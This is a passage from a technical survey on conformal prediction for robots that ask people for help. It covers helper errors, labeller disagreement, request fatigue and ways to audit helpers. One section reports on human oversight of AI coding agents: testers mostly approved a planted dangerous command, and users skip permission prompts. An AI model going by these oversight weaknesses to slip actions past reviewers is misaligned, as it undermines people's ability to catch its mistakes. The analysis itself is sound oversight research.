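| Scores at the next step | Yellow 0.60, green 0.35 | Put the green block back 0.65, blue 0.20, yellow 0.10 |
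| Options that pass | Both | Only "put the green block back" |
| What the robot does | Asks again | Puts the green block back without asking |

The helper who picked green did nothing wrong, and may have had a good reason, such as the green block being closest to the edge of the table. The labels were right too. But picking green took the task outside the calibration, which covered the situation after blue was picked and not the one after green. The model may handle both equally well, but the proof doesn't apply to the second.

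Leaving the path can be very common. If the robot asks about both the first and the second block, and the helper picks at random among the acceptable ones, the helper follows the ranking with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Counting every departure as a failure would lower an 85% bound to about 2%. That is far too pessimistic for a task in which any order works, but the theorem guarantees nothing higher for this helper.

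The same rule in S-ATLAS may be harder to follow, because a robot team often has many workable plans. If two robots could both fetch the tomato, a user might sensibly send the nearer one, but the rule requires the action with the higher score.

The robot could instead ask the helper to tick every acceptable option, then choose the highest-ranked of those itself. The helper would only have to judge which options are acceptable, and the robot would stay on the calibrated path. The helper's answers would be slightly longer.

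To include every acceptable option on the list, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* calibrates on the lowest-scoring one instead. At the first step of the blocks task, this means using green's score of 0.25 rather than blue's 0.40, which loosens the threshold. The paper's stated aim is for the system to ask about all the plausible choices rather than guess what the user has in mind.

The better score depends on why several options count as correct. Someone who would enjoy either a Coke or a Sprite loses nothing if the robot brings the Coke without asking, and KnowNo's score allows this. Someone who says "the bin over there" has one bin in mind, although the words fit two. The list should then contain both bins, but with KnowNo's score it might contain only the one the model rates as more likely.

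Covering every acceptable option doesn't fully solve the blocks problem either. When the researchers build a calibration sequence, they mark all the acceptable options, but the robot carries out only one, and the next situation depends on which one. A user who tends to choose differently will still lead the robot into situations that are rare or absent in the calibration set.

### When people disagree about the answer

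Designers often collect labels from several people and keep the majority's choice. This removes random slips, but it also removes real disagreement. Suppose ten people see the same kitchen, and seven want coffee in the ceramic mug while three want the glass one. A model that predicts these preferences accurately gives the ceramic mug a probability of 0.70 and the glass one 0.30. The majority label is always "ceramic", which has a nonconformity score of 0.30. If every calibration case looks like this, the threshold is 0.30 and the list holds only the ceramic mug, so the robot never asks which mug a person prefers. Coverage is 100% for the majority's choice but only 70% for what a randomly chosen person wants.

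The loss can be large in practice. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) used data from dermatologists who often disagreed about which skin condition a patient had. When the researchers calibrated on a single voted label per case, with a coverage target of 72%, coverage of the dermatologists' opinions fell short by 10 percentage points on average. The paper describes much of this kind of disagreement as "irresolvable", meaning that more opinions wouldn't settle it.

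Einbinder and colleagues calibrated on individual opinions and checked the lists against the majority, and coverage was too high. Stutz and colleagues did the reverse, and coverage was too low. A household robot whose labels come from a panel is in the second situation, because it is calibrated on the panel's majority vote but one person answers its questions.

Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws a label for each case at random, in proportion to the opinions. In the mug example, about 30% of the cases would get the label "glass", with a nonconformity score of 0.70. For an 85% target, the threshold would rise to 0.70, so both mugs would pass and the robot would ask for help.

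Drawing one label per case keeps the full guarantee of 1 − ε, but the threshold then depends on which labels happen to be drawn. Drawing several labels per case makes the threshold steadier but lowers the proven guarantee to 1 − 2ε, or 70% for an 85% target. In the experiments, actual coverage stayed close to the target. A third version sets aside some calibration cases for an extra correction, which brings the guarantee very close to 1 − ε.

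All three versions cover the opinions of people like the labellers, and a given user may be unlike any of them. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) describes another approach, which covers the whole spread of opinions instead of a single label. A robot with that information could tell that people differ about mugs, which is a good reason to ask, but it would still have to ask to find out what this user wants.

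### The same person on another day

Calibrating on one person's labels avoids these disagreements but ties the guarantee to that person's judgement. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit. A person watches a robot (a small drone in the experiments) and stops it whenever its behavior seems unsafe. Conformal prediction then marks out a region around the states in which the person stopped it. With probability at least 1 − ε, this region contains the next state that the same person would call unsafe. A warning system based on the region misses at most a fraction ε of the unsafe flights.

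"Unsafe" here means whatever the labeller judges to be unsafe. Feldman and colleagues point out that people tolerate different drone speeds near them, and that a labeller who stops flights early will produce a more cautious warning system. A guarantee based on a bold labeller's data therefore doesn't cover a nervous bystander. The method also assumes that the set of unsafe states stays the same over time. If the labeller's tolerance changes from day to day, the guarantee applies only to the standard they used when labelling.

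Coverage can hold even when the person is inconsistent. Suppose someone wants the ceramic mug on 70% of mornings and the glass one on the rest, with no pattern. If they label the same 100 scenes on two different days, about 42 of the labels will change. But the labels from both days come from the same distribution, so the calibration set reflects the person's inconsistency, and coverage holds. Coverage is at risk when the proportions differ between calibration and use, as might happen if the person labels everything on a Saturday but uses the robot on workdays.

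Einbinder and colleagues use a result by Barber and colleagues, from work on conformal prediction beyond exchangeability, to limit the damage. Let d be the total variation distance between the distribution of calibration cases and that of new cases. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In its simplest form, the bound is

coverage ≥ 1 − ε − d

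A designer therefore has to calibrate with ε − d instead of ε to keep the original target. The 2022 version of Einbinder and colleagues' paper has a plus sign here, which must be a slip, because a larger ε would shorten the lists when they need to be longer.

Suppose the Saturday labeller would answer differently on a workday in 6% of situations, so that d is at most 6%. If the target is 85%, coverage on workdays is still at least 79%. Guaranteeing 85% on workdays requires calibrating for 91%. The robot's lists depend on the situations and the threshold, so if only the person's wishes have changed, the robot asks for help as often as before. For a kitchen robot that asks in 67% of tasks, with a helper who answers 5% of requests wrongly, the disagreement lowers the success bound from 81.7% to 75.7%.

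Disagreement affects longer tasks more, because changing any one label changes the sequence. If 6% of the labels change at each of three steps, up to 18% of the sequences differ, and the bound on coverage falls to 67%.

The bound assumes the worst case, in which every changed answer moves from an option on the list to one that isn't on it. It also requires a value for d. Einbinder and colleagues call d difficult to estimate and doubt that the adjustment is of much practical use. Wang and colleagues mention a robust form of conformal prediction that is valid for every distribution within a chosen distance of the original, but someone still has to choose that distance.

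A designer can estimate an upper limit on d for two days by asking the same questions on both and measuring the share of answers that change. This limit is subject to sampling error and can be far too high, as with the mugs, where 42% of the answers change but d is zero. It is simpler to spread the labelling over several weeks, so that the calibration set contains the person's Saturdays and workdays in roughly the right proportions. Neither approach helps if the person's wishes change for good, and the robot then has to keep learning from new answers.

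*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated questions in this way to language models playing the person who answers. In a game of twenty questions, the model answered each question three times, and all three answers agreed for 92% to 96% of the questions. In a medical task, where the model is given a patient's details, repeated answers agreed 94% to 98% of the time. Two different models also agreed on 94% of the medical questions, which is about as often as one of them agreed with its own earlier answers.

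These figures are little evidence about people, whose circumstances change from day to day, because they come from a language model given identical inputs. They matter for robot research because models often stand in for the human helper, and a simulated helper that answers inconsistently isn't the fixed function that KnowNo's proof assumes. In the medical task, between 81% and 96% of the inconsistent answers involved a switch to or from "not sure". If a robot treats "not sure" as a missing answer and waits, such a switch prevents a success but doesn't cause a wrong action.

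Consistent answers can still be wrong. When Huang and colleagues checked 200 of the medical answers by hand, 7% were clear errors, mostly because the model had answered a related question instead of the one it was asked. In one case, the model was asked what type of hair loss a patient had and answered with how long it had lasted.

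## Does frequent asking make the answers worse?

The success bounds so far assume that the helper's error rate, η, stays the same whether the robot asks twice a day or two hundred times. But a robot that keeps asking may tire or annoy its helper, who then answers less carefully or stops answering.

This creates a feedback loop. When a designer lowers ε, the robot's lists get longer and it asks more often, which may raise both η and the non-response rate, ν. All of these enter the bound for single-decision tasks when the robot gives up on unanswered requests:

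success rate ≥ 1 − ε − h(η + ν)

### How a stricter setting can backfire

The first three columns of this table are invented, and the helper always replies in time, so ν is zero.

| ε | h | η | Success bound | Success bound if η stayed at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50% | 4% | 83% | 83% |
| 5% | 80% | 12% | 85.4% | 91.8% |
| 1% | 95% | 20% | 80% | 95.2% |

The strictest setting gives the worst bound. Lowering ε from 5% to 1% raises coverage by 4 points, but the share of tasks lost to wrong answers rises from 9.6% to 19%. If the helper's error rate had stayed at 4%, the strictest setting would have given the best bound.

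Lowering ε backfires whenever hη rises by more than ε falls. In this example, most of the harm comes from the helper's answers getting worse. With η still at 12%, the extra requests in the last row would add only 1.8 points to hη. The strictest setting does worse than the middle one once its own η exceeds 14.3%, or 26.7% if η is the same at both settings.

To make answers worse on average, fatigue also has to outweigh the effect of easier questions. When ε shrinks, the robot starts asking about cases where it used to act alone. These cases tend to be easy for the model, and in the labelling trials by Cresswell and colleagues, they tended to be easy for people too. The helper's average error rate could therefore fall as the robot asks more, even if each answer became slightly less reliable.

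Calibration can't show whether frequent asking makes the answers worse, because the calibration set contains no answers given during use. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar feedback loop. The robot keeps a safety margin around the predicted positions of pedestrians, but pedestrians change course in response to the robot, which can invalidate a margin calculated beforehand. The method therefore plans a route, simulates how people would react, recalculates the margin and plans again.

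A designer could set ε the same way, by choosing a value, measuring the helper's answers at the resulting help rate, and then adjusting ε. However, pedestrians who change course undermine coverage itself, whereas with a tired helper the robot can fail even though coverage still holds. Simulating this process would also require a model of how people respond to frequent questions.

### What a tired helper might do

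The effect of fatigue on the guarantee depends on what the helper does.

| The helper | Effect on the success bound | Effect on the risk of a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| refuses or ignores the request | ν rises | none, if the robot gives up safely |
| answers late | ν rises if there is a deadline | rises if the robot acts on an outdated answer |
| answers carelessly | η rises | rises |
| always takes the first option | η becomes the share of requests where the first option is wrong | rises, and the helper never halts the robot |

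A helper who always chooses the first option can cancel the benefit of asking. In the kitchen experiment by Ren and colleagues, the robot found a correct plan in 87% of tasks with a perfect helper and in 62% when it always took its highest-scoring option. A helper who always chose the first option would reduce the robot's success rate to about 62%, which implies an η of at least 37%. A smaller ε wouldn't help, because the helper would answer every additional question with the option the robot would have chosen itself.

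A smaller ε could even encourage helpers to always pick the first option, because that option is correct in most of the added questions.

### When do people stop helping?

Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of request frequency directly in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*. In an online experiment, 140 people each controlled an IT worker who went from room to room in a virtual office, often under time pressure. Each person met a mail robot 20 times. Depending on the group, the robot asked the person to lead it to a room during 20% to 100% of these encounters.

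Of the 1,260 requests, people led the robot to the correct room in 29.3%, clicked "Can't Help" in 21.3% and ignored 45.3%. In the other 4.1%, they helped inaccurately or agreed by mistake. In the bound's terms, ν was about 67% and η about 4%. Inaccurate help was so rare that the researchers grouped it with refusals, so the results don't show whether frequent requests made people more careless.

When people had free time, the frequency of requests made no significant difference. When they were busy, frequent requests made them less likely to help. Nanavati and colleagues fitted this formula to the data:

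probability of help = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), where f = u − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ

Here u is the person's general helpfulness, which is 0 for a typical person. Busyness, b, is the minimum time the person needs to reach their next room divided by the time available. Frequency, ρ, is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked for help. The table applies the formula to a typical person.

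| Busyness | Chance of help if the robot asks at 1 in 5 encounters | Chance of help if it always asks | Times helped per 100 encounters, asking at 1 in 5 | Times helped per 100 encounters, always asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free time (b = 0) | 49% | 49% | 10 | 49 |
| Medium (b = 1/7) | 24% | 11% | 5 | 11 |
| High (b = 1/3) | 7% | 0.8% | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Asking a moderately busy person five times as often brings only about twice as much help, and asking a very busy person five times as often reduces the total help. The exact figures depend on the shape of the formula, and the raw data showed no steady decline as requests became more frequent.

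Differences between people mattered even more. A moderately busy person who was one standard deviation more helpful than average would agree to 58% of requests from a robot that always asked, compared with 11% for a typical person.

The office workers gained nothing by helping, but participants in *Help, Anyone?* (Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, 2016) needed the robot for their own task, and the results were very different. Pairs of participants built Lego models at separate desks while a robot carried bricks and showed them instructions. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot and made every second movement go wrong during a 20-minute phase. The robot then asked for help, for example by saying it was lost and asking someone to push it back to its docking station.

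The 38 participants responded to all 112 requests, although one pair did so only after the experimenter told them to follow the robot's instructions. People soon became annoyed by the frequent requests but kept helping. Each pair received only about six requests, so the experiment can't show what would happen after weeks of questions.

It also gives some evidence that practice helps. When the robot failed in ways the experimenters hadn't planned, participants tried the fixes it had suggested earlier. Some started towards the robot before it had finished asking.

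Someone who asks a household robot to heat their dinner is more like the Lego builders than the office workers, because they want the task done. They may rarely refuse to answer. Annoyance could still make their answers careless, but pushing a robot back to its docking station gives people little opportunity to answer carelessly.

### Choosing a better moment

In a second experiment, with 100 people, Nanavati and colleagues let the robot decide when to ask. They compared two simpler robots with one that considered both how helpful the person had been and how busy the person currently was. Each robot met the person 20 times.

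| What the robot considered | Average requests | Average times helped | Average times refused or ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past helpfulness and busyness | 7.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Busyness and frequency of requests, but not the individual | 9.6 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Past helpfulness only | 10.4 | 3.5 | 6.9 |

About half of the first robot's requests succeeded, compared with a third for the others. Some participants noticed that it asked at better moments, such as during their breaks. But a robot that asks only when people are likely to agree will have a higher success rate even if asking less often doesn't make them more willing to help.

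If KnowNo's list holds several options, it has to ask for help even when the helper is busy, or give up the guarantee. When waiting is safe, it could save the question until the helper has a break, but the delay would use up part of any deadline.

### When do people stop checking?

Users of AI coding agents can face far more requests than the participants in these robot experiments. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. These approvals aren't necessarily careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

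To test whether people were checking permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Since the earlier requests were ordinary, this resembles an experiment on false alarms, in which people stop reacting to a warning that is usually unnecessary.

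Fatigue can explain only part of the result, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest. Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly.

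For a robot, the test measures how often the helper halts it when no option is correct. If that rate fell from 17% to 5%, the success bound would stay the same, but the robot would take more wrong actions. In the earlier example, the robot asked for help in 9 of 100 tasks when the correct option was not on its list. A helper who halted it in 17% of those tasks would prevent one or two wrong actions, and one who halted it in 5% would usually prevent none.

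KnowNo asks people to choose among several options, so they can't just click "approve". The closest equivalent is a habit of taking the first option, which Anthropic's test didn't measure. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they examine some requests more closely than others, though plans may also need more changes than single commands do.

Code review provides evidence over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents, made over seven months by 400 people who each did at least ten. The table compares each reviewer's earlier and later reviews, except for comments, where it compares the first and last tenths.

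| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from proposal to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Yu and colleagues think that habituation under a growing workload best explains this pattern. But they had no direct measure of the agents' code quality, and if it improved, more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable. Reviewers didn't become more lenient towards code written by people, which fits either explanation. In a statistical model, a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, but the two are hard to separate because they increase together.

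The delays would matter for a robot even if the reviewers' judgement stayed the same. With an eight-hour deadline, fewer than half of the earlier reviews would have been late, compared with more than half of the later ones. A growing backlog may explain the increase, so it doesn't show that reviewers had become less willing to help.

Some users turn the questions off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Of the 290 incident reports studied in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved automatic approval. According to the paper, users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session. Incident reports can't show how often automatic approval causes harm, since they leave out the sessions that went well. A robot whose user turned off its questions would have to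 act on its top-scored option or stop.

A higher approval rate can also be a sign of trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. An earlier Anthropic study found that experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as small. Experienced users may be checking less often but at better moments, which an approval rate alone can't show.

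None of these studies varied how often a robot asked for help and then counted the helper's wrong choices from its lists. They make it plausible that η rises with more frequent asking, but they don't show whether it would rise steeply enough to produce the reversal in the invented example.

### Asking fewer needless questions

If frequent questions make answers worse, a designer can reduce the number of questions without lowering coverage by improving the model's scores, so that fewer wrong options pass the threshold. Raising ε would also reduce the number of questions, but it would lower coverage.

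Introspective Planning, by Liang and colleagues, does this without retraining the model. For each of 400 example tasks, people mark the valid options and the language model explains why they are valid. When the robot gets a new instruction, the system retrieves the three examples with the most similar instructions and adds them to the prompt. The model then reasons about the new task before scoring the options. Correct options tend to get higher scores in calibration, so the threshold is stricter and more wrong options fall below it.

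Liang and colleagues compared this with KnowNo on 200 household tasks, using GPT-4 and a coverage target of 85%.

| | KnowNo | Introspective Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the robot asks | 77.5% | 63.0% |
| Unambiguous tasks in which the robot asks | 51.3% | 6.4% |
| Lists containing the correct option | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Confident decisions that are wrong | 35.3% | 21.6% |

The percentages imply that 78 of the 200 tasks were unambiguous. KnowNo asked needless questions in 40 of them and Introspective Planning in 5. The total number of tasks with a question fell by less, from 155 to 126, because Introspective Planning asked in 121 of the ambiguous tasks and KnowNo in 115.

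With an η of 10%, this cut in the help rate would add about 1.5 points to the success bound. The gain would be larger if having fewer needless questions kept the helper alert. The measured η might still rise, because the remaining questions are harder on average. A designer should therefore compare hη, the share of tasks lost to wrong answers, rather than η alone.

Introspective Planning had little room to ask less often on this test. The other 122 tasks, or 61%, were ambiguous, so even a robot that asked only when necessary would ask almost as often. Asking less than that would require clearer instructions, knowledge of the user's habits or guessing.

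CoFineLLM, by Wang and colleagues, changes the model itself. Ordinary fine-tuning only rewards a high score for the correct action. CoFineLLM's added penalty grows with the score of the strongest wrong action on the list:

penalty = max(0, highest score of a wrong action − threshold)

If the correct action doesn't pass the threshold, there is no penalty, so the model first learns to get the action right and then to rule out the alternatives. Because training changes the scores, the system recalculates the threshold at regular intervals.

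The table compares grid-world test results for CoFineLLM and the same fine-tuning without the penalty. With a perfect helper, CoFineLLM's share of correct plans was the same or slightly higher at every target.

| Coverage target | Steps with a request, ordinary fine-tuning | Steps with a request, CoFineLLM | Missions with a request, ordinary fine-tuning | Missions with a request, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
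| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 23.7% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 40.0% | 29.7% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 62.2% | 61.7% |

The penalty helps most at lenient targets, where the robot already asks little. At a 96% target, it makes almost no difference to the share of missions in which the robot asks for help. Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in requests, since the original model had asked at every step. Neither paper tested whether people gave better answers when the robot asked less.

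### Shorter lists can mean more interruptions

Ren and colleagues measure help by the average number of options the robot shows the human. There is a theorem that conformal prediction minimizes this average if the model's scores are true probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover the number of questions the robot asks, but Liang and colleagues take it to suggest that such robots need "the least human intervention".

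Suppose that in every task a model scores the four options 0.70, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.07, and that these scores are the true probabilities of each option being correct. The shortest lists with 85% coverage always contain the top two options, so the robot always asks. Another robot tosses a coin before each task. On heads it lists all four options and asks, and on tails it lists only the first and acts. Its coverage is also 85%, the average of 100% and 70%.

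| | Always list the top two | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 85% | 85% |
| Average length of list | 2 | 2.5 |
| Tasks in which the robot asks | 100% | 50% |
| Success rate if η = 10% | 76.5% | 80% |
| Wrong actions without asking | 0% | 15% |

The robot with shorter lists interrupts its helper twice as often and completes fewer tasks. CoFineLLM's results also show that list length and request frequency are only loosely connected. At the 95% target, its penalty shortened the average list by only 2.5%, from 1.138 options to 1.109, but cut the share of steps with a request by 24%. The penalty applies only when the list contains a wrong action alongside the correct one, so it targets interruptions more directly than the theorem does.

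The last row of the table shows the drawback of asking less often. The first robot always asks, so an attentive helper can halt it whenever the correct option is missing. The second acts alone in half of its tasks, and in 30% of those it makes a mistake that nobody has a chance to stop. Such mistakes may be acceptable in return for fewer interruptions if the robot is sorting socks. If it is using a microwave, always asking may be better despite the lower success rate, provided that the helper still reads the questions.

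## Can the helper's errors be measured and included in the bound?

Asking fewer questions gives a helper fewer chances to make mistakes, but the success bound still depends on the helper's error rate, η, which someone has to measure. Ren and colleagues left human error to future work in 2023, and few robotics papers have addressed it. As of late 2026, no published robot planner appears to measure its helper's errors and subtract them from a conformal success bound. The theorem by Liu and colleagues comes closest because it includes the expert's failure rate, but their simulations used another program as the expert.

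Other recent papers address fallible helpers but offer no guarantee. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, note that KnowNo assumes correct answers and try to make questions easier. They asked 1,200 people which features of everyday objects were most memorable. Their system asks about the feature that best separates the candidates, such as color, and breaks ties in favor of the more memorable one. It identified the right object 88.5% of the time in a test limited to one question per scene. Easier questions may lower η, but a designer still needs to know its value.

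The repairs below mostly combine existing statistical methods with the corrected bound, and few of them have been tried on a robot.

### Reserving part of the error budget

The simplest fix is to reserve part of the 15-point failure budget for wrong answers and use the rest as ε, as in the earlier calculation for a known η. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to groups of language models, adding the failure probability of each violated assumption to the bound.

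To estimate η, the designer draws a random sample of requests where the correct option was on the list, determines the right answers independently and counts the helper's mistakes. Suppose the helper makes none in 60 answers. If η were above 4.9%, this would happen less than 5% of the time, since 0.951 to the power of 60 is about 0.05. So η is at most 4.9% with 95% confidence. The table shows how much this and other results would lower the guaranteed success rate of KnowNo's kitchen robot, if h is at most 67%.

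| Mistakes in 60 audited answers | Upper limit on η | Points reserved for the helper | Points left for ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 3.3 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 12.4% | 8.3 | 6.7 |

Showing that a helper's η is at most 1% takes a larger audit, with 299 correct answers in a row. Longer tasks also use up the budget faster. The food-sorting robot asks 1.74 questions per task, so an η of 4.9% would use 8.5 of the 25 percentage points in its budget.

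The designer must then remeasure h, because the robot may ask more often at an ε of 11.7% than at 15%. If h rises to 75%, missing options and wrong answers together could cause failures in 15.4% of tasks, which is over the limit. For single-decision tasks, the new help rate can be measured without a helper, because the lists depend only on the model's scores. But η may have changed too, since the robot now asks different questions and more of them, so the audit should use answers collected at the final setting.

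### Combining the confidence levels

KnowNo's calibration has at most a 1% chance of missing its target, and the audit's limit on η has at most a 5% chance of being too low. The chance that at least one of these failures occurs is at most the sum, 6%, whether or not they are related. If h were known exactly, the 85% success bound would therefore hold with at least 94% confidence.

In practice, h is also an estimate. Suppose the robot asked in 134 of 200 test tasks. For 95% confidence overall, the designer could allow a 1% chance of failure for the calibration and 2% each for η and h. The upper limits then rise to 6.3% for η and 73.8% for h, and the helper's share of the budget grows from 3.3 to 4.7 percentage points.

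The designer can instead measure the product hη directly, by drawing whole tasks at random and counting those in which the robot asked, the correct option was on the list and the helper got it wrong. If there are none in 90 tasks, about 60 of which would involve a request, hη is at most 3.5% with 96% confidence. Together with the 1% allowed for calibration, this again gives 95% confidence overall, but it lowers the guaranteed success rate by 3.5 percentage points instead of 4.7 and needs no separate estimate of h.

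### Who checks the answers?

An auditor can check a helper's answer about whether a plate is microwave-safe by inspecting the plate, but can't check an answer about which mug someone wanted in the same way. Users could write down their preferences before the robot asks, giving the auditor something to compare their answers with. A designer could also plant questions with known answers, though these add to the helper's workload and may differ from real requests.

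Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, discuss the same problem for language models. They argue that an estimate of reliability is only as good as the reference answers and the test cases, and they advise recording a model's output before anything else changes it. In one of their examples, GPT-4 wrote valid plans for 40 of 100 block-moving problems, and the number rose to 88 after a checking program sent faulty plans back for revision. With a robot, both the helper's first reply and the option the robot finally carries out are worth recording. The bound depends on the final option, but the first reply shows whether the person or the software made the mistake.

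A language model could audit far more answers than a person, but the designer would have to correct for its mistakes. If it accepts a share s of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, then

share of right answers = (share accepted − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a lenient model accepts 99% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If it accepts 97% of the helper's answers, η appears to be 3% but is about 5%.

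People still have to check enough answers to estimate s and f, and those checks can take more work than auditing the helper directly. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to exam questions. A model judge reduced the number of human checks needed in only 6 of 56 pairings on text questions, and in none on questions with images. One judge was right 84% of the time but would have required about four times as many human checks as a direct audit.

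Choi and colleagues also tested how to divide an audit between groups of answers. With 200 checks, the estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when each group's share of the checks matched its size, and by 4.6 points when every group got the same number. For a robot, the groups could be preferences, common sense and safety. Proportional sampling works well for estimating the overall η but poorly for a small group in which errors are dangerous. If 15.5% of requests concern safety, as in the AmbiK dataset, an audit of 60 includes only about nine of them. Even if all nine answers are correct, the audit shows only that the error rate on safety questions is below 28%, so these questions need a separate audit.

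### Testing the robot and the helper together

A designer can also skip these separate estimates by running complete tasks with real helpers and counting the successes. Suppose 170 of 200 tasks succeed, or 85%. The exact lower limit with 95% confidence is 80.2%, the success rate at which 170 or more successes would happen only 5% of the time.

The robot would need 179 successes in 200 tasks to prove a success rate of at least 85%. A robot whose true success rate is 85% would reach that number in fewer than one in 20 such tests. Running more tasks slowly narrows the gap between the observed rate and the rate that can be proved. Succeeding in 1,700 of 2,000 tasks, or 85%, would still prove a rate of only 83.6%.

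The main advantage of this test is that it doesn't require a model of the human. Tired helpers, late replies, misread answers and dropped bowls count as failures only if they ruin the task, so a mistake that someone corrects in time doesn't count as one. The guarantee no longer depends on conformal prediction, though the robot can still use it to decide when to ask.

But the result applies only to similar tasks and helpers, and only if the robot asks about as often as it did in the test. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) notes that earlier research hadn't examined how people with different knowledge of the scene or the robot's interface respond to the same request. Engineers who test their own robot know both unusually well. If home users answer 20% of requests wrongly, compared with 5% for the engineers, the kitchen robot's bound falls by about 10 points.

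The number of helpers also matters. If ten people handle 20 tasks each, one careless person can spoil several tasks, so the 200 results aren't independent. If results from the same helper have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 results contain about as much information as 69 independent ones. The 80.2% limit would then be too optimistic for a new helper.

Testing several values of ε and keeping the best favors settings that were merely lucky. If designers test five settings on 200 tasks each, a simple correction is to use 99% confidence for each one. For a setting with 170 successes, this reduces the lower bound on the success rate from 80.2% to 78.2%.

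Standard conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to limit the average of a chosen loss, can't always be used to bound task failures. It assumes that the loss changes in only one direction as the threshold moves, and task failures violate this assumption when a stricter ε leads to more wrong answers. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) states that the standard guarantee can then fail arbitrarily badly, and it provides guarantees for such cases.

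Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that when a threshold is chosen from m candidates using n calibration cases, the risk can exceed its target by an amount on the order of √(log m / n). Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises this amount by about 41%, while using four times as many cases halves it. For a robot, each case would have to include the helper's answers, which makes it much more work to collect than a labelled picture.

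### Choosing lists that people answer well

A designer can choose the threshold that makes people and the model most accurate together, instead of fixing coverage and accepting whatever the helper does. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) develops such a method for labelling tasks. The person must choose from the model's list of labels, so a one-item list leaves no choice, as with KnowNo. For a single decision, the accuracy the method maximizes is therefore the robot's success rate, leaving aside physical failures.

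A calibration set allows only as many different thresholds as it has cases. For each threshold, the method estimates how often the person would choose correctly and subtracts a margin for sampling error. It then keeps the threshold with the highest result.

The estimate comes from how people answer when every option is available. If C is the share of people who choose an option in that situation, then

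chance of a correct choice = C of the correct option / sum of C over the listed options

Suppose 70% of people choose the right bowl from a full menu, 20% choose a similar one and 2% choose a plate. If a shorter list has only the two bowls, the estimated chance of a correct choice is 0.70/0.90, or 78%. If it has only the right bowl and the plate, the chance is 0.70/0.72, or 97%. Both lists have two options and include the right one, but choosing correctly is much harder when the options are two similar bowls.

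This formula assumes that the relative appeal of two options doesn't depend on what else is on the list. People often violate this assumption, for example when a third bowl makes one of the other two look like the sensible compromise. Straitouri and colleagues found that their method still helped simulated experts even when they strongly violated it. In a test on photographs, an expert simulated from people's earlier answers was right 94.7% of the time alone, and a classifier was right 92.8% of the time. Together they reached 98.7%, but nobody used the lists in this test.

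The margin for sampling error can be large. With 1,200 cases and 95% confidence, it is about 6.5 points, and the chosen threshold is only guaranteed to be within about 13 points of the best one. In the simulations, it came much closer. Better experts got longer lists, which makes sense because they lose less by having more options.

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) replaced the formula with answers from real people. In their study, 2,751 participants made 194,407 choices about photographs in 16 categories. The method tries different thresholds and gradually discards those that lead to worse answers.

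To learn faster, it assumes that someone who picks the correct option from a long list would also have picked it from a shorter list that still contained it. One answer then gives information about many thresholds, so about seven well-chosen answers can cover all 120 possible thresholds. No experiment can fully test this assumption, because nobody can answer the same question for the first time with two different lists. On average, though, participants were more accurate with shorter lists, except on very easy photographs.

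The study also compared people who had to choose from the list with people who could select "Other" and give a different answer. The first group was more accurate at every competitive threshold.

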